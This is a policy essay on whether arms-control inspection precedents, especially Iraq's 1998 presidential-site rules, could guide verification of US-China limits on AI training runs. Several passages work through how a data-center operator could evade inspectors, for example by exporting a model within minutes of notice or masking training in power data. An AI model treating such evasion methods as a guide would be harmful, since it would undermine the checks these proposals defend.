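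Some governments also suspect others of violating the Convention, so a lack of suspicion does not explain the absence of challenge inspections. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker 2026) reports that the United States, Israel and several of their allies believe Iran has long had an illegal program. Israel told the OPCW in July 2025 that Iran was making weapons from anesthetics, and that Israeli forces had destroyed a research complex involved in this work the month before. Israel could not have requested an inspection of the complex because it has signed but not ratified the Convention, though the United States could have. Stricker works for a think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, and the accusations remain disputed, but governments created challenge inspections for cases like this.

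OPCW members have never requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because the possibility of one deters cheating. Governments may also fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. The lack of requests is consistent with all of these explanations. Members have instead asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain.

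The OPCW does practice challenge inspections, and in May 2025, 13 inspectors trained in Slovakia with real chemical agents on scenarios that included them. Exercises like this can teach inspectors to take samples safely, but they are a poor test of how a government with something to hide would behave. The deadlines in Part X run from the inspectors' arrival at a point of entry, but 51 members had not designated one by the end of May 2025, and another 20 had given no usable information about visas.

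Funding has since become a more serious problem for the OPCW. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported on 23 November that the organization was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. The OPCW may have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has used its inspection rules on a real suspect either. The United States and the Soviet Union did use managed access under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that managed access applied to missile bases and support facilities that the two governments had listed by name, as Annan and Aziz later listed the presidential sites. That treaty collapsed in 2019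 after each side accused the other of violating it. By April 2026 the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired.

Article 7 has the widest acceptance. At the end of 2025, Additional Protocols were in force in 144 states and with Euratom, the European nuclear agency. When the United States government sent its protocol to the Senate, it included an arrangement with the IAEA that specified some of the measures the government would use to protect sensitive information during managed access, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). Agreeing on such measures in advance leaves less to dispute when inspectors arrive. If the two sides have not yet agreed, the IAEA may use its rights in the meantime.

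The number of protocols does not measure how often hosts invoke Article 7 or how well it works against a host that is cheating. A country can also choose not to be bound by a protocol. Iran signed one in 2003 but has not brought it into force. Iraq signed one in 2008, and it took effect in October 2012. If the IAEA now wanted to take samples at a government compound in Baghdad, Iraq could ask for managed access, which it had no right to do in 1998.

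## What data center inspectors would need to see and what operators would protect

Chemical inspectors can test for nerve agent without learning a factory's pesticide recipe. Avoiding trade secrets would be harder in an AI data center, because the violation and the operator's main secrets would both be computations.

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above a set number of arithmetic operations. Daley uses much the same example, because rivals who would not accept a limit on AI might still want warning of what the other is building. One possible threshold is 10²⁵ operations, above which the European Union's AI Act already puts extra duties on general-purpose models, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

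Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 Nvidia H100s, AI chips that together cost about $500,000, would need 7.3 days for 10²² operations. On the same assumptions, a run at the threshold would take:

- 1,000 × 7.3 days × 16 chips ≈ 117,000 chip-days
- about 12 days on 10,000 chips, or 3.2 percent of their time in a year
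- a little over one day on 100,000 chips, or 0.3 percent of their time in a year

An operator could also spread an undeclared run thinly over the whole year. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for about 97 percent of the chips' time at the smaller site and 99.7 percent at the larger one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of task into checking the work that operators declare and making sure there is no other work. Under this agreement, the declared runs would be easier to check, because an operator that has admitted to a large run has less reason to lie about it. It would be harder to show that the chips weren't used for another large run the rest of the time. Inspectors would need evidence about permitted work, such as answering customers' questions or analyzing satellite pictures for an army, so many of the secrets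 at risk would have nothing to do with a violation.

### Four things to establish

Daley names several of the secrets in this table:

| What inspectors must establish | What they would examine | Commercial secrets nearby | Military or intelligence secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are | Racks, serial numbers, deliveries | How much capacity the company has | How quickly the state can mobilize computing power; weak points in the guarding |
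| How they are connected | Cables, switches, network plans | How the company gets thousands of chips to work together | Bottlenecks that an attacker could target |
| What they are running | Code, data, network traffic, power use | Model weights, training methods, customer data | Weapons or intelligence work on the same chips |
| Whether the records are complete | Logs, totals of power and traffic, other sites | The pace of experiments; who the customers are | Which sites do secret work |

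The most valuable commercial item is probably a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

An inspector who walks through a data center can count chips and follow cables but can learn almost nothing about what the chips are computing. The inspector would still see where the guards stand and how a thief might reach the servers, so counting chips mostly endangers the site's physical security. Checking the computations and the records endangers the information on the chips.

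### Commercial and military secrets

A company mainly fears that someone will copy its work. If inspectors never see the weights, code or training data in readable form and cannot take copies off site, the company loses little. Customer data needs similar protection, partly because it belongs to people who never agreed to an inspection.

A rival could learn something useful about an army or intelligence agency just from knowing where its data center is, or that the site's power use jumped during a crisis. Encrypting the data would hide neither fact, so military sites also need limits on what inspectors learn about location, timing and total activity, and on how often foreigners enter the building.

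In practice the two kinds of secret overlap. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that in some futures AI code could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. This is good advice for new data centers, but it does not help much if an intelligence agency already rents part of an existing one.

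### Counting chips and guarding the exits

The simplest proposals treat AI chips somewhat as the IAEA treats uranium. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each government has 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. The government must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as working until the monitoring body certifies that it has been destroyed. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the chips is there.

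To keep the chip count accurate between visits, Scher and Thiergart suggest pointing cameras at the chips, monitoring the gates jointly and sealing equipment so that tampering shows. Gate monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 missile treaty, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles but not enter the site. An inspector at a data center's gate could similarly confirm that no chips had left, without seeing any code.

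Cameras covering the servers would put physical security at risk because they would also record who works on the servers and when. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes continuously monitoring who enters, which devices they touch, and the monitoring equipment's cables, but only spot-checking seals and components. Other sensors would check for hidden radio or sound transmissions and send inspectors only an alarm.

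These measures work only at data centers that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days. Several smaller sites might split the run between them, since developers are getting better at training one model in several places.

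Scher and Thiergart would therefore track new chips from the factories that make them. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds. Baker and colleagues would also use whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A whistleblower could reveal a site that no camera covers, but might also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement, so they want whistleblower programs to be narrow and confidential.

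### Watching the network

During a large training run, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. A chip answering users' questions (inference) sends out much less. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to rule out training at some sites. They propose groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to everything else. Such a group could answer questions in text but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

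Inspectors could check the limit on connection speed from the cables and switches, without seeing any code. Of all the proposals, it may offer the best protection for the least exposure. However, the operator might have to give up work with images and video, which needs faster connections, and the limit would stop working if developers learned to train models with much less communication.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data center without letting inspectors read it. Their method uses hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can calculate the hash again and see whether it matches, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. The system would work like this:

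1. Devices sit on every data cable between the chips and the outside world.
2. They rewrite some of the technical labels on the data and adjust its timing, so that the operator cannot use either for hidden messages.
3. They hash the contents and send the inspectors only the hashes.
4. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else got out.
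5. The operator stores the original data.
6. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility that checks it without showing it to them.

However much traffic there was, a random check of 3,200 records has a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record if the operator has misreported one in a thousand, but only about a 0.3 percent chance if it has misreported one in a million. The lower rate of misreporting could matter for data centers because an undeclared training run might send out little except the finished model.

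The devices also do not detect training directly. They make it hard to send the results of training out by cable, so guards must stop people from carrying a model out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Power use is another possible signal. Ansari reports that software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data on power, network traffic and chip activity, but only with cooperative operators. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could disguise training by accepting, say, a 20 percent slowdown. Researchers have begun to study such deception. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, cites recordings with training episodes hidden inside declared inference work.

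### Re-running samples of the work

A matching hash shows that the operator has not altered its data since the device recorded it, but the operator could still have described the work falsely. To check the description, inspectors would repeat a sample of the declared work and see whether they got the same result.

Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data center that both governments trust. They consider such a place difficult to create, and say that the method's major downside is that it needs access to the operator's code. Cankaya would instead use an isolated environment inside the operator's own site:

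1. The inspectors send in their choice of records through a link that carries signals in only one direction.
2. The operator supplies the original data and the details necessary to repeat the computation.
3. Each side's own trusted computers check the data against the hashes, direct a repeat of the computation and judge whether it followed the rules.
4. The two sets of computers compare their verdicts and release a brief result to both sides only if they agree.

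Neither government would have to trust the other's chips. Cankaya considers this essential because a manufacturer can hide sabotage in a chip so well that even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. The confidential data would also stay at the operator's site.

A failed check would not prove that the operator had cheated, because a cosmic ray can change a stored value and AI computations do not always give exactly the same output twice. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, and proposes that both sides agree in advance on an investigation to attribute each failure to either error or malice.

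The method may also be less ready for training than for inference. A comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. In the meantime, an agreement about training runs would depend on those audits, which can happen only after a model has been trained.

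### Lighter access at the most sensitive sites

Scher and colleagues would let the monitoring body set different rules for different data centers. A site important to national security might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, and they admit that other countries may find special treatment unfair.

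Lighter access makes sense only if instruments can do the inspectors' work, and for the most part they cannot yet. Until they can, a government that wanted to hide a training run would have good reason to put it in a site with lighter access. The draft addresses this by requiring the operator to switch off any group of chips for which no method gives enough assurance, and inspectors or instruments confirm that the chips stay off. An intelligence agency might then have to choose between keeping its secrets and using its chips. It is hard to imagine one accepting that choice, which is probably the largest political obstacle to the proposal.

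### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley uses Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to argue that hosts must be able to check on their monitors. This is part of a requirement he calls "filterability", which means that monitors should assess compliance separately from everything else.

Cankaya's designs come closest to meeting this requirement, because the operator can check every message to the inspectors. But Daley argues that even a series of bare compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such clues with satellite images and hiring records, or store them to analyze later with better AI. By the same reasoning, the number of hashes from a data center might show how busy it was, unless the device sent them at a constant rate.

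Daley wants researchers to measure how much information each method leaks when inspectors use it repeatedly and combine the results with other data. He also wants limits on how long monitors keep what they collect. He concedes that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody has shown filterability is possible against a hostile state.

His larger worry is political. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which will make the other side less sure of its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the fear of spying worse. In early 1963, during negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

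Daley also points out that if inspectors find a run after the developer has trained and copied the model, they learn about it too late to give warning. Any system that collects hashes now and checks them months later has this weakness. If an agreement is meant to provide early warning, inspectors would have to check samples during training.

### Whose inspectors

What an operator needs to hide also depends on who the inspectors are. The study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, which Uppsala University published in June 2026, covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It distinguishes inspectors the parties send to each other, inspectors from an organization the treaty creates, and inspectors from an existing organization.

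In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, and organizations supplied the inspectors in 4.9 percent of cases. In treaties with more members, organizations supplied them in 47.4 percent of cases. Organizations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. Continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services would come first, and inspectors would visit to follow up on anything unusual. Some unusual readings would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse a powerful country. This is a sensible response to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose challenge inspections have never been used.

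The numbers are less helpful for an agreement between only the United States and China. Bilateral treaties have nearly always relied on the parties' own inspectors. In this case, those inspectors would work for the rival with the most to gain from the secrets. Even in multilateral treaties, organizations supplied the inspectors less than half the time.

Pay is another problem, because an inspector who had learned how one company trains its models could earn far more by working for a competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

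### What is ready now

| Source | Ready now or within about a year | Needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip registries and counts | Jointly monitored gates (under two years); tamper-evident seals and packaging (one to five years); chips that report their location (two to four years) |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programs and interviews | Chip features, network devices and power sensors, which operators could probably get around today |
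| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to share knowledge or pool resources | Rules on data center computations, which they expect five years of serious effort to make verifiable |
| Scher and colleagues | On-site inspection, and switching chips off | Secure remote monitoring (two to five years) |
| Ansari | Cloud billing records; detecting training at cooperative sites | Counters inside chips (18 months to four years to develop, then four more to spread) |
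| Cankaya | Most of the parts, which are already on the market | A complete and tested system; the paper is a draft that invites criticism |

These estimates differ mainly because they assume different amounts of access. Scher and Thiergart write that physical inspection can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover even intelligence agencies' AI without exposing their secrets. A government could start soon if it accepted permanent foreign inspectors in its data centers, but otherwise it would have to wait for devices that nobody has finished.

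Scher and Cankaya work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers proposed the draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. That may make them more hopeful about verification.

### Outside access in December 2026

Ansari finds that regulation in the European Union, the United States and Britain has relied on companies' own figures for the computing power they use in training, with no independent technical check. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if their developers agree.

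The newest arrangement is American. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Each also agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the same date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

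These auditors will differ from international inspectors mainly in whom they work for. A company hires its own auditor and can normally write confidentiality into the contract and sue over a leak, but it would have little recourse against a foreign government that copied its model weights. The auditors will also check companies that have volunteered for safety audits, whereas inspectors under the agreement would need the right to search for a training run that an operator was trying to hide.

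## Whether the presidential-site rules are a sound precedent for data centers

Research on AI verification mostly takes its precedents from treaties and permanent agencies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites short-notice chemical weapons inspections and New START, a 2010 treaty that provided for 18 inspections a year of American and Russian nuclear forces. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, covers proposals that borrow from the IAEA, several arms control treaties and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

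Iraq comes up in this literature for other reasons. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes it as a country that nearly built nuclear weapons despite being inspected, which led governments to strengthen inspections. Scher and colleagues mention UNSCOM only when they cite the air strikes of December 1998 as a precedent for using force against a state that breaks an AI agreement.

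Nobody seems to have proposed the presidential-site rules as a model for data centers, so the argument below is one an advocate could make. It is worth considering because the 1998 rules applied to a host that had already refused inspectors access, which has rarely happened under the treaties.

1. A host that refuses ordinary inspection may accept a special procedure.
2. Outside observers ease the host's fears.
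3. Giving the host notice does little harm.
4. Inspectors can limit what they learn without defeating the inspection.
5. The exemption stays small, and the access lasts.

If all five premises are true, governments could reasonably use similar rules for data centers that hold commercial or military secrets. Some premises matter more than others, since an agreement could work without observers but would fail if advance notice let the host remove the evidence.

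### Premise 1: a host that refuses may accept special terms

Iraq is good evidence that a government's willingness to admit inspectors can depend on who is asking. In December 1997 Aziz ruled out any special arrangement for the presidential sites, but two months later he signed one. He had objected partly to who was asking. A government can care a great deal about that, and inspectors give up fairly little by conceding it. A Chinese general might find it easier to admit a team under a neutral official than one under an American.

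But objections to on-site inspection have often succeeded. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that Soviet objections to it held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements finally reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. That was one of several disputes that sank the proposal, and the convention still has no inspectors. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program in violation of the convention until defectors exposed it.

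So the parties may settle for monitoring from outside, or for no monitoring at all. Outside monitoring worked tolerably well for missile silos. It would work badly for an agreement about training runs, because satellite photographs of a data center don't show what its chips are computing.

Granting special terms after a refusal also gives hosts a reason to refuse. Iraq got the 1996 modalities after it closed four sites to inspectors, and the memorandum after it closed eight. An AI agreement could sensibly avoid this by writing the special terms in advance and giving them to every party. The chemical and nuclear treaties already do this, so an advocate of special terms for data centers could cite them instead of Iraq.

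Baker and colleagues suggest another way to discourage refusals. The parties could presume that a state that won't cooperate is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation, or they could define the refusal itself as a violation. The palace dispute is a strong reason to prefer the second option, which penalizes a refusal without requiring anyone to guess the motive. American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals as proof of hidden weapons, and they were probably wrong.

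### Premise 2: observers ease the host's fears

A diplomat at a palace could see most affronts to dignity, such as an inspector barging into a bedroom or insulting a minister. In a data center, the main danger is that someone will copy the model weights, the code or a customer's data, which can happen without any visible sign.

An alert diplomat in a server hall could still notice some things:

- an inspector plugging a drive into a machine
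- an inspector photographing a screen
- a visit to a room that has nothing to do with the task
- a bag that leaves fuller than it arrived

Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training facility, and an observer at the door could help enforce that. But the observer could not tell whether a monitoring device was recording more than the parties had agreed, or whether data was leaving through a cable. Even Ekéus and Butler, who led UNSCOM, apparently did not know about the antennas that American technicians hid in its relay stations, and a visiting ambassador would have had no chance of finding them.

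Engineers could replace the diplomats as observers, but an engineer with the skills to recognize the theft of a model would also have the skills to steal one. The host could reduce this risk by giving the observers access only to the inspectors' equipment, not to its own servers. Better still, its own engineers could examine the equipment. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that both sides vet, and Scher and colleagues want a log of everyone who opens the training data. With such devices and logs, the host would no longer depend on what an observer in the room notices.

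Diplomats would still be useful in one role, as witnesses to a refusal. An American team's report that a Chinese operator had kept it waiting for three hours would be harder to dismiss if a Brazilian diplomat had waited with the team. However, Iraq demanded a diplomat in every building, which made the diplomats a bottleneck, and an operator could make the same demand for every server hall.

### Premise 3: notice does little harm

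Suppose a data center has 100,000 AI chips, and its operator learns that inspectors will arrive in 24 hours. The chips are in Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks, a design in wide use that puts 72 chips in a rack weighing more than a tonne. All the other figures here are illustrative:

- Twenty crews work around the clock, and each needs two hours to disconnect a rack and get it out of the building.
- The operator's most valuable model takes up two terabytes, roughly a trillion numbers at two bytes each.
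- The site has an outside connection that carries 100 gigabits per second.

Removing the hardware would take almost six days:

- 100,000 chips ÷ 72 ≈ 1,389 racks
- 20 crews × 12 racks a day = 240 racks a day
- 1,389 ÷ 240 ≈ 5.8 days

Sending the model somewhere else would take less than three minutes:

- 2 terabytes = 16,000 gigabits
- 16,000 ÷ 100 = 160 seconds

The operator can stop the workload with a single command, plus perhaps a few minutes if it wants to save its progress. By the time the inspectors arrived, the operator could have stopped an undeclared training run, copied the model to another country and deleted the original, with more than four-fifths of the chips still in place.

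This conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were far off. With a connection a tenth as fast, transferring the model takes 27 minutes. With 100 crews, removing the racks still takes more than a day. Shorter notice would not help inspectors much. The IAEA can sometimes demand access to a building on two hours' notice, which is long enough to send the model 45 times at the speed originally assumed.

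Advance notice is a greater risk than the example suggests, because a cheater would not need to move all of the chips. If 10,000 of the 100,000 were undeclared, they would fill 139 racks, and the same crews could remove them in about 14 hours. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days, and the chips in these racks are faster than H100s. A day's notice is therefore enough to hide the hardware for a serious violation, unless someone is watching the gates.

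Even so, removing 10,000 H100s would show up in the electricity company's records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with that much computing power draws about 10 megawatts continuously. A drop in power use does not prove much by itself, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines can draw as much, and the same paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. But at a registered site, inspectors could compare past power use with what the declared chips should have used.

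The checks that survive a day's notice are mostly ones that someone prepared before it:

| Check | After a day's notice |
|---|---|
| Counting chips against a register filed earlier | Works, because missing chips show |
| Looking for undeclared chips | Unreliable unless someone watches the exits |
| Seals and cameras already in place | Work, if tampering shows |
| Tracing cables between racks | Mostly works, though the operator can change software settings in minutes |
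| Checking old network traffic against stored hashes | Works |
| Electricity records held by the supplier | Work, but show only how much power the site used |
| Interviewing staff | Weaker, because the operator has had a day to coach them |
| Seeing what the chips are running | Fails |
| Searching the operator's own files and logs | Fails |

Preparation matters because it can give inspectors a record to check against. Under the system that Cankaya and colleagues propose, an operator who deleted the original data after hearing of a visit would only make things worse for itself, because it would later have to produce data that matched the hashes. UNSCOM had no comparable record of what the palaces had contained.

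Data-center operators can fairly argue that they need some notice to protect their customers, clear screens and keep visitors away from high-voltage equipment. A day's notice does little harm if the inspectors already have the evidence, but that condition isn't met in inspections like UNSCOM's, where the evidence sought was still inside the buildings.

Inspections of suspected secret sites would also be of that kind, since nobody would have installed devices there. Scher and colleagues would give the host 24 hours to open such a site. During that time, officials from another party could watch it and search the people and vehicles that left. These terms are much stricter than the chemical treaty's. They would prevent the host from removing server racks, but not from sending a model out over a cable.

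### Premise 4: inspectors can learn less and still do their job

Duelfer's team only spot-checked documents and computers during the 1998 visits, and most of the buildings contained neither, so the visits did not show whether spot checks would have worked in a full office.

Nuclear arms control provides better evidence. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. They also accepted the risk of having inspectors close to secret equipment. If governments could accept that, they could probably accept foreigners counting chips in a data center.

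Checking computations without exposing them is harder. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which data centers would contain hardware built only for verification, and a separate data center that both sides had checked would analyze the results without revealing the underlying data. Single-purpose hardware makes sense because it has fewer ways to leak. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced the leakage in six limited verification tasks. This is encouraging, though a rival could still combine the results of many such tasks.

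*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. Fewer companies would then risk exposing their secrets, but a cheater could avoid inspection by using a medium-sized cluster.

The premise is plausible for hardware but has not been proved for workloads. Iraq's experience is mainly a warning about promises, because UNSCOM offered confidentiality it could not guarantee.

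### Premise 5: the exemption stays small and the access lasts

The best feature of the 1998 rules was their fixed list of eight sites. A fixed list would be harder to make for military data centers, because countries keep building new ones and the category is vague. A data center that trains battlefield AI or runs military logistics is "neither purely civilian nor unambiguously military", according to the Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans*.

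A government could therefore often make the label true. It could make a commercial cluster partly military just by renting some of the chips and running an intelligence agency's work on them, which might take an afternoon.

One possible brake is a cap on the total, like the test-ban treaty's limit of 50 square kilometres for restricted sites. The arithmetic is discouraging. On the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 117,000 chip-days on H100s:

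- 117,000 chip-days ÷ 365 days ≈ 320 chips
- 117,000 chip-days ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 2.3 days

If a country could exempt more than about 320 H100s from all checks on their use, it could secretly complete such a run within a year. With 50,000, it would need two or three days. No modern army would settle for 320 chips, so no politically realistic cap would make a full exemption safe. At most, a military site could safely get different monitoring. The presidential-site rules were an arrangement of this kind, since they changed who inspected the sites and how, but did not formally exempt any room.

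A better way to limit use of the label is to attach a drawback to it, as Scher and colleagues' rule about switching off unverifiable chips would do. The label might also be a disadvantage in wartime, because it strengthens an enemy's argument that the site is a legitimate target. But civilian status gives data centers little protection now. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

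Someone also has to reject false labels. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body decides how to monitor each site, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Reciprocity might restrain them, since any exemption one claimed would be available to the other. But it could also lead to wider exemptions, because both countries' armed forces would like them and might easily agree on them, to everyone else's detriment. Scher and Thiergart expect political will and the loss of privacy to be large barriers to inspecting military factories.

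Lasting access matters even more for data centers than it did for palaces, because an idle cluster can start training a model at once, while turning an empty palace into a weapons laboratory would take months. Ansari considers physical inspection deployable today but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Visits like those in 1998 would therefore be inadequate even if the host never objected to more of them.

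Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date and provides for continuous on-site verification. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters during that year. Under such terms, Amer Rashid, the Iraqi oil minister, could not have claimed that he had agreed only to a few visits. It is unclear whether the United States or China would actually surrender or disable its clusters before leaving.

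The rules would also need regular changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still largely hold, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. Annan's Procedures sensibly allowed for revision in the light of experience, but each revision of an AI agreement would give a reluctant host another chance to bargain.

Baker's history gives some reason for hope. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, so a limited start need not be a failure. Duelfer hoped for similar growth when he called the palace visits a precedent, but Iraq refused the next step. The nuclear systems probably grew because most of the governments involved wanted the agreements to continue, whereas Iraq wanted the inspections to end.

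### Coercion

The largest difference between the two cases is coercion. Iraq was a defeated state under binding Security Council orders and the threat of air strikes, whereas the United States and China are permanent members of the Council, and either can veto an order against itself.

Even nonbinding texts have met opposition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* covers two General Assembly resolutions, one of which only urges states to pursue efforts to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI.

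The evidence for the first premise is much weaker where there is no threat of force. Iraq accepted special terms when the alternative was bombing, and nobody knows whether it would have accepted them otherwise. The threat may also have helped during the visits. When Iraq gave way over the helicopter, the Council had warned of "severest consequences" about a month earlier. Even with that threat, the access lasted for only one round, and rules that weak would probably do worse without it.

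On the other hand, coercion was part of what made Iraq so difficult to inspect, because its leaders expected no reward for cooperating. A country that freely joins an agreement presumably expects to gain from it, so it may have less reason to obstruct inspections.

Scher and colleagues' draft shows how hard it is to replace the Security Council. Every member of the draft's executive council would have to consent to a challenge inspection. The only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. The draft allows military strikes as a last resort, but a threat to strike a nuclear power is hard to believe.

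### A weaker host state

The precedent fits better where a powerful country inspects data centers in a weaker one, as the United States might in a Gulf state that wants American AI chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a Biden administration program that let approved data center operators receive advanced chips under rigorous compliance measures. The United States could make inspections one of the conditions for receiving chips.

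This leverage is milder than bombing and in some ways more useful. The supplier can settle the terms before any chips arrive, when the host is most willing to agree. It can also refuse to supply a cluster that the host insists on calling military. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the host will need more of them and has a reason to keep admitting inspectors, whereas UNSCOM had nothing to offer Iraq in return for a second visit.

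The host's fears would also be more like Iraq's. It could not send its own inspectors to data centers in Virginia, and it would wonder what American intelligence was learning. After the Iranian drone strikes, a Gulf government could reasonably worry, as Aziz did about his map, that a floor plan would guide an attack. Neutral observers would matter more here than between equals, because the weaker country has few other ways to hold inspectors to their promises.

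The leverage is limited because the host might buy chips from China instead or have a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments have historically not invoked challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power.

### A voluntary agreement between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The next exchange in their new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI was due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), neither side has explained how this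 will work.

None of this requires the United States or China to show the other anything. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate.

Voluntary agreements can include intrusive inspections. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, combining six features that include how deeply inspectors can look and whether the inspected side can delay them. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow, with START I at 58.7, New START at 56.8 and the 1987 INF Treaty at 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. Wan and colleagues conclude that political symmetry explains the high scores better than the danger of the weapons does,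 because each superpower had the same reason and ability to demand strict checks from the other.

The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, and they measure what the texts allow, not what the inspectors found. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in fourth place with 48.8, also fits the explanation badly, because Iran accepted inspections in return for sanctions relief and did not get to inspect anyone. Symmetry and pressure both seem able to produce strong rules, but only symmetry is available between the United States and China.

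Wan and colleagues doubt that AI agreements will allow such intrusive inspections, and expect access to systems and training data to be significantly harder to introduce and justify. Daley adds that each side must believe that a small lead in AI won't turn into lasting dominance. Inspection rules can't create that belief, and a government that expects to win the race has little reason to give its rival warning.

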